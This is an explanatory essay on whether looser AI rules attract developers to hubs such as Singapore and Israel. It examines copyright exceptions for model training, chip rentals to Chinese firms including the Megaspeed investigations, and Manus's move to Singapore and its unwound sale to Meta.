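The Israel Innovation Authority argues that rules much stricter than America's would drive AI developers out of the country. If so, rules looser than other countries' might attract foreign developers. Three cases help test this idea. Singapore and Israel let developers train models on copyrighted works more freely than the EU does. Data centres in South-East Asia rented American chips to Chinese companies that could not freely buy them. Manus, a Chinese AI company, moved to Singapore and sold itself to Meta.

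### Races to the bottom and to the top

Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about what happens when governments compete for companies. Their standard example is company registration in the United States. A company can register in any state, regardless of where it does business, and the other states accept that state's law on the duties directors owe to shareholders. Delaware earns large fees this way, and most of the biggest American companies have registered there. In 1974 William Cary, a former head of the US securities regulator, argued that competition for those fees had led to a "race to the bottom" in which states weakened shareholders' protection. Ralph Winter, a law professor, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in badly governed companies, so states would compete to offer better law.

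The political scientist David Vogel described a different pressure toward stricter rules in his book *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers built cars that met those limits to sell in such a large market, and other states later adopted similar limits. Vogel called this the "California effect", and Bradford's Brussels effect builds on it.

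If Cary's argument holds for AI hubs, governments will loosen their rules one after another and developers will move to wherever the rules are loosest. If Winter's holds, hubs will compete to offer dependable rules, because customers and investors value them. If the California effect holds, exporters in a hub will build to the strictest large market's rules, and may then ask their own government to adopt those rules so that local competitors face the same costs.

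Which prediction is right depends largely on whether other governments accept the hub's law. Other states accept a company's Delaware registration, but a car sold in California has to meet California's rules wherever it was built.

### Copyright and the training of models

Training a language model involves copying huge numbers of texts, and copyright law normally requires permission to copy. Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 lets anyone, including a commercial developer, copy works for "computational data analysis", which includes using them to improve a computer program. The developer needs lawful access to the works, so it can't bypass a paywall, and it may not use the copies for other purposes. Publishers cannot opt out, even by banning the copying in their terms of use.

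Israel has no such statute. In December 2022 its Ministry of Justice published an opinion that training usually counts as fair use, a flexible exception in Israeli copyright law. The opinion does not cover models trained only on one author's works to compete with that author, or the output of trained models. Courts do not have to follow it, so it gives developers less certainty than Singapore's act.

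The EU also allows commercial text and data mining, but copyright owners can opt out. Under the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including these opt-outs. According to one of the Act's recitals, this duty applies wherever the training took place.

Suppose a developer in Singapore wants to train a model on 10 million news articles, and the publishers of 2 million of them have opted out. Singapore's copyright law lets it use all 10 million if it has lawful access to them. If it also wants to sell the model in the EU, it should leave out the 2 million. Training a second model for other markets would usually cost too much, so customers in Jakarta would probably also get the model trained on 8 million articles. Singapore's copyright exception is therefore worth most to developers that don't plan to sell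 in Europe.

Each country's copyright law, however, generally covers only copying that happens there, and the AI Act does not make copying in Singapore an infringement in Europe. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the AI company Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. A developer that trains in Singapore may therefore avoid some lawsuits, though the European Commission can still fine it if it has no copyright policy.

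This gives developers a reason to train in Singapore or Israel, but there is no well-documented case of one moving to either country because of its copyright rules. A developer could move a training run without announcing it, so the lack of known cases isn't conclusive. Other considerations probably matter more than copyright rules, though. American developers can already argue fair use at home, and in two cases in June 2025 federal judges accepted that argument for training on books. Anthropic agreed later that year to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim over pirated copies, but Singapore's exception requires lawful access, so it would have been an uncertain defence against that claim too. Large training runs also need cheap electricity, land and chips. Singapore is short of land and cheap electricity, and a local company now needs an American licence for the chips.

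### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Chip rental is better evidence that looser rules attract business. According to Garekar, until the US government acted in November 2026, data centres in South-East Asia could legally provide computing power to Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which could not freely buy the chips themselves.

Megaspeed International, a cloud company incorporated in Singapore, became the best-known business of this kind. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in about two years. In October 2026 the company was building a large data centre in Kota Tinggi, Malaysia.

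Two governments have been investigating Megaspeed. The US Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, says Commerce began looking into possible export violations in 2024. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June. That month, American officials also inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

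Singapore's investigation began separately in February 2025 and concerns possible false declarations about server purchases. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says Singapore first learned of US interest in the company through the American inspection on 24 June. For about four months, then, both governments were investigating Megaspeed without Singapore knowing about the American case. The US statement says American agents carried out the inspection with Singaporean law enforcement. Both accounts can be true if Singapore helped with the inspection that day but had not known about the US investigation before then.

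In February 2026 the Singaporean police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. They did find that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, so they issued her a warning and barred her from returning. Their investigation of the company and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

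The police also wanted records from Super Micro, an American server supplier, but say the company cooperated only to a limited extent. Singapore asked US authorities for help in July 2025 and several times from September, but says it received little.

On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, describes this as barring the company from American semiconductors, although suppliers can still apply for a licence, with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips, and did not state that any diversion had occurred.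 Some press reports blur this distinction. Singapore's prime minister said afterwards that his country's investigation would continue, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, Stan notes. It says it has cooperated with US authorities and hired an American law firm to count all its chips. By late November, neither government had announced charges against it.

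It is easy to confuse Megaspeed's lawful business with what investigators suspect.

| Activity | Legal position before the November 2026 chip rule | What authorities allege or have found |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips in South-East Asia to a Chinese company | Generally treated as lawful, though BIS now disputes the status of some past arrangements | No offence in the rental alone |
| Selling controlled chips to a Chinese-owned company abroad | US licence needed since November 2023 | The US is investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations, without publishing details |
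| Sending controlled chips on to China | US licence needed | The Entity List notice cites a risk, not a finding |
| Lying to a supplier or to Singapore's customs about where servers will go | A crime in Singapore | Charges against five people and six companies, not including Megaspeed |

Confusion about the second row may have helped some buyers. When the US government said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, some companies apparently thought that Chinese-owned businesses outside China could buy chips freely. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a single anonymous Reuters source in the chip supply chain, who thought hundreds of thousands of chips had moved through this gap in about a year. The licence requirement had applied all along, so the buyers had either misread the rules or broken them. But BIS's guidance of May 2026 did not require data centres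 to switch off chips they were already running, so any buyers that had benefited could keep using the chips.

### The server prosecutions

Singapore's criminal cases over servers began with raids in February 2025. The main allegation in the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) is that, between November 2023 and February 2025, three officers of a group of companies called Aperia falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of the group's companies would be the final user of servers it was buying. The police say a fourth person made false statements to Super Micro through another company. This type of fraud carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison. The police have also blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, which they say one of the accused bought partly with criminal proceeds.

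On 13 November 2026, prosecutors brought 41 money-laundering charges against a fifth person. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the charges concern 917 servers that two further companies bought from Aperia. Prosecutors have charged five people and six companies in total. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The alleged fraud began in the same month that the United States started requiring licences for chip sales to Chinese-owned companies everywhere. The timing fits the theory that tighter American rules created demand for intermediaries. But the published charges don't name a final destination, and the police may not know it. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said that the servers went to Malaysia and that Singapore could not see what happened to them beyond its own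 borders. He called the case unrelated to speculation about evading American controls. Lying to a supplier to get goods is fraud under Singaporean law whether or not the United States restricts them.

These prosecutions are therefore poor evidence of regulatory arbitrage, because the alleged offences broke Singapore's own law.

### Who gained from the rentals?

Chip rental was good business for data centres for as long as it lasted. An imaginary operator spends $300 million on chips and earns $120 million a year from renting them, after running costs. After three years it has made a profit:

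3 × $120 million − $300 million = $60 million

The operator profits even if a new American rule then makes the chips worthless. But the country where it is registered loses overall if the rule costs other local companies more than $60 million in delays and lost customers.

Something like this may have happened to Singapore. The home affairs ministry says that the servers in its investigation went through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singaporean market. Malaysia got the equipment, at least for a time, and Singapore got some company registrations and trading profits. The November 2026 chip rule, which Garekar describes as aimed at Megaspeed and similar companies, then imposed its licence requirement on local companies with no connection to Megaspeed. Nobody has published figures for Singapore's gains and losses, but most of the companies that now need licences are not the ones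 that profited.

When a hub lets companies use a gap in a larger power's rules, those companies keep the profits, while the larger power's response applies to the whole hub. Each company therefore has too little reason to stop, even when stopping would be better for the hub.

### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, tried to change which country's rules applied to it by moving to Singapore. Its Chinese founder set it up in 2022. It raised $75 million from Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, in April 2025 and moved that July. Meta bought it at the end of December for more than $2 billion. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that Meta promised to end all Chinese ownership of the company and to close its services in China.

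China's commerce ministry began a formal investigation in January 2026. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the sale. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) describes the decision as a one-line statement. Caixin Global (2026) lists the export of Chinese technology and the effect on competition among the concerns behind the decision.

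The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order named the Manus "project" rather than a particular company. It concludes that moving a business's legal home abroad won't protect it from Chinese regulators if its founders, core technology or research still have links to mainland China. That reading is reasonable, but the order was one line long and gave no reasons. It is unclear, for example, whether China would have acted if the founder had started the company in Singapore.

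Meta complied. In June, early investors including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus announced in August that it would become independent again. AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) adds that Manus would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December 2025, partly to comply with regulations in some places.

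By October Manus had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) also cites a report that the company was considering a joint venture incorporated in China to prepare for a share listing in Hong Kong. A source said the listing process would not start before 2027. The company may therefore return to China's legal system, which it had left.

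Manus's annualised revenue reportedly grew from about $100 million when Meta bought the company to about $500 million by June 2026. But its move to Singapore did not lead to a lasting sale to an American buyer, which had seemed the main advantage of a Singaporean address. If Manus moves its headquarters to China, or a Chinese company becomes its ultimate parent, it will also need an American licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world.

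Singapore's light AI rules probably had little to do with the move. O'Melveny says that some Chinese technology companies change their legal home to cope with conflicting Chinese and American restrictions. Singapore served that purpose because it was neither China nor the United States, so a Singaporean AI act would have made little difference.

### Where does a looser rule still pay?

In these cases, the value of a looser local rule depended on what the larger power's rule applied to.

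| What the foreign rule applies to | Example | Value of a looser local rule |
|---|---|---|
| The product | The AI Act's copyright duty for models sold in the EU | Useful for sales outside the EU |
| The owner | US licences for buyers with a Chinese ultimate parent | None for those buyers |
| The chip | US licences for chips going to Singapore | Very little without the licence |
| A business's origins | China's order to undo the sale of Manus | Little for a company with Chinese roots |
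| The place of the activity | Copyright law on copying during training | Potentially large |

Delaware could compete for company registrations because other states accepted its law. Singapore cannot compete for Chinese chip customers in the same way, because the US government does not treat a chip buyer as Singaporean merely for having an address there. China did not treat Manus as Singaporean on that basis either. Lowering its standards further would not help Singapore in either case, so it has little reason to join the race to the bottom that Cary described.

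Looser rules still help with purely local services. A clinic in Singapore that uses an AI system on patients there is usually outside the AI Act, so it benefits directly from cheaper compliance. Testing can also be easier in a state with looser rules. The AI Act exempts laboratory development before a product goes on sale, but generally not real-world tests, so a company might prefer to try out a delivery robot in an Israeli port.

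Some chip rental to Chinese companies also remains possible without a licence, if it falls below the November rule's threshold or is for recommender systems. This business depends entirely on BIS's licensing rules, which BIS can change.

A company that sells hiring software has little to gain yet from leaving the EU for a country with lighter AI rules, because the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply to it until December 2027. If companies that serve only non-European customers start leaving the EU around then, that would be the first good evidence that the Act itself drives AI businesses to countries with looser rules.

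### Considered policy or evasion?

Officials in the hubs deny that light rules are an invitation to evade other countries' laws. Singapore's home affairs ministry says it expects companies to take foreign export controls into account. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, says about 6,000 American companies operate in the country. They bring far more business than a few chip traders could, so the government has a strong reason of its own to protect Singapore's reputation.

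The history of the copyright exception also supports the hubs' case. Singapore's government consulted on copyright reform for years before parliament passed the 2021 act, and ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. The act's drafters cannot have been trying to lure companies away from the EU's AI Act, because its copyright duty did not yet exist. The exception also has conditions, including lawful access. A country can reasonably decide that researchers and start-ups should be able to analyse works they have lawfully obtained, and the EU made a similar choice in 2019, with an opt-out for rights holders.

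The defence is weaker for chips. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore had adequate laws, that the problem was enforcing them, and that every country along the supply chain would have to enforce its own. This describes legal responsibility fairly, but it left nobody responsible for the rentals, since neither American nor Singaporean law restricted them. Singapore could have required data centres to identify their largest customers without adopting any American control. The rentals would still have been legal, but the government would have learned earlier how much of the country's standing depended on a few companies.

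A government's good motives also do not rule out arbitrage. Chinese companies rented chips in South-East Asia because American law prevented them from freely buying the same chips. The distinction between policy and evasion matters more for how the larger power responds. A government that can show it chose its rules for domestic reasons, and that it prosecutes fraud, has a better case for an exemption. Singapore is now making that case in Washington, but its companies are already subject to the licence requirement.
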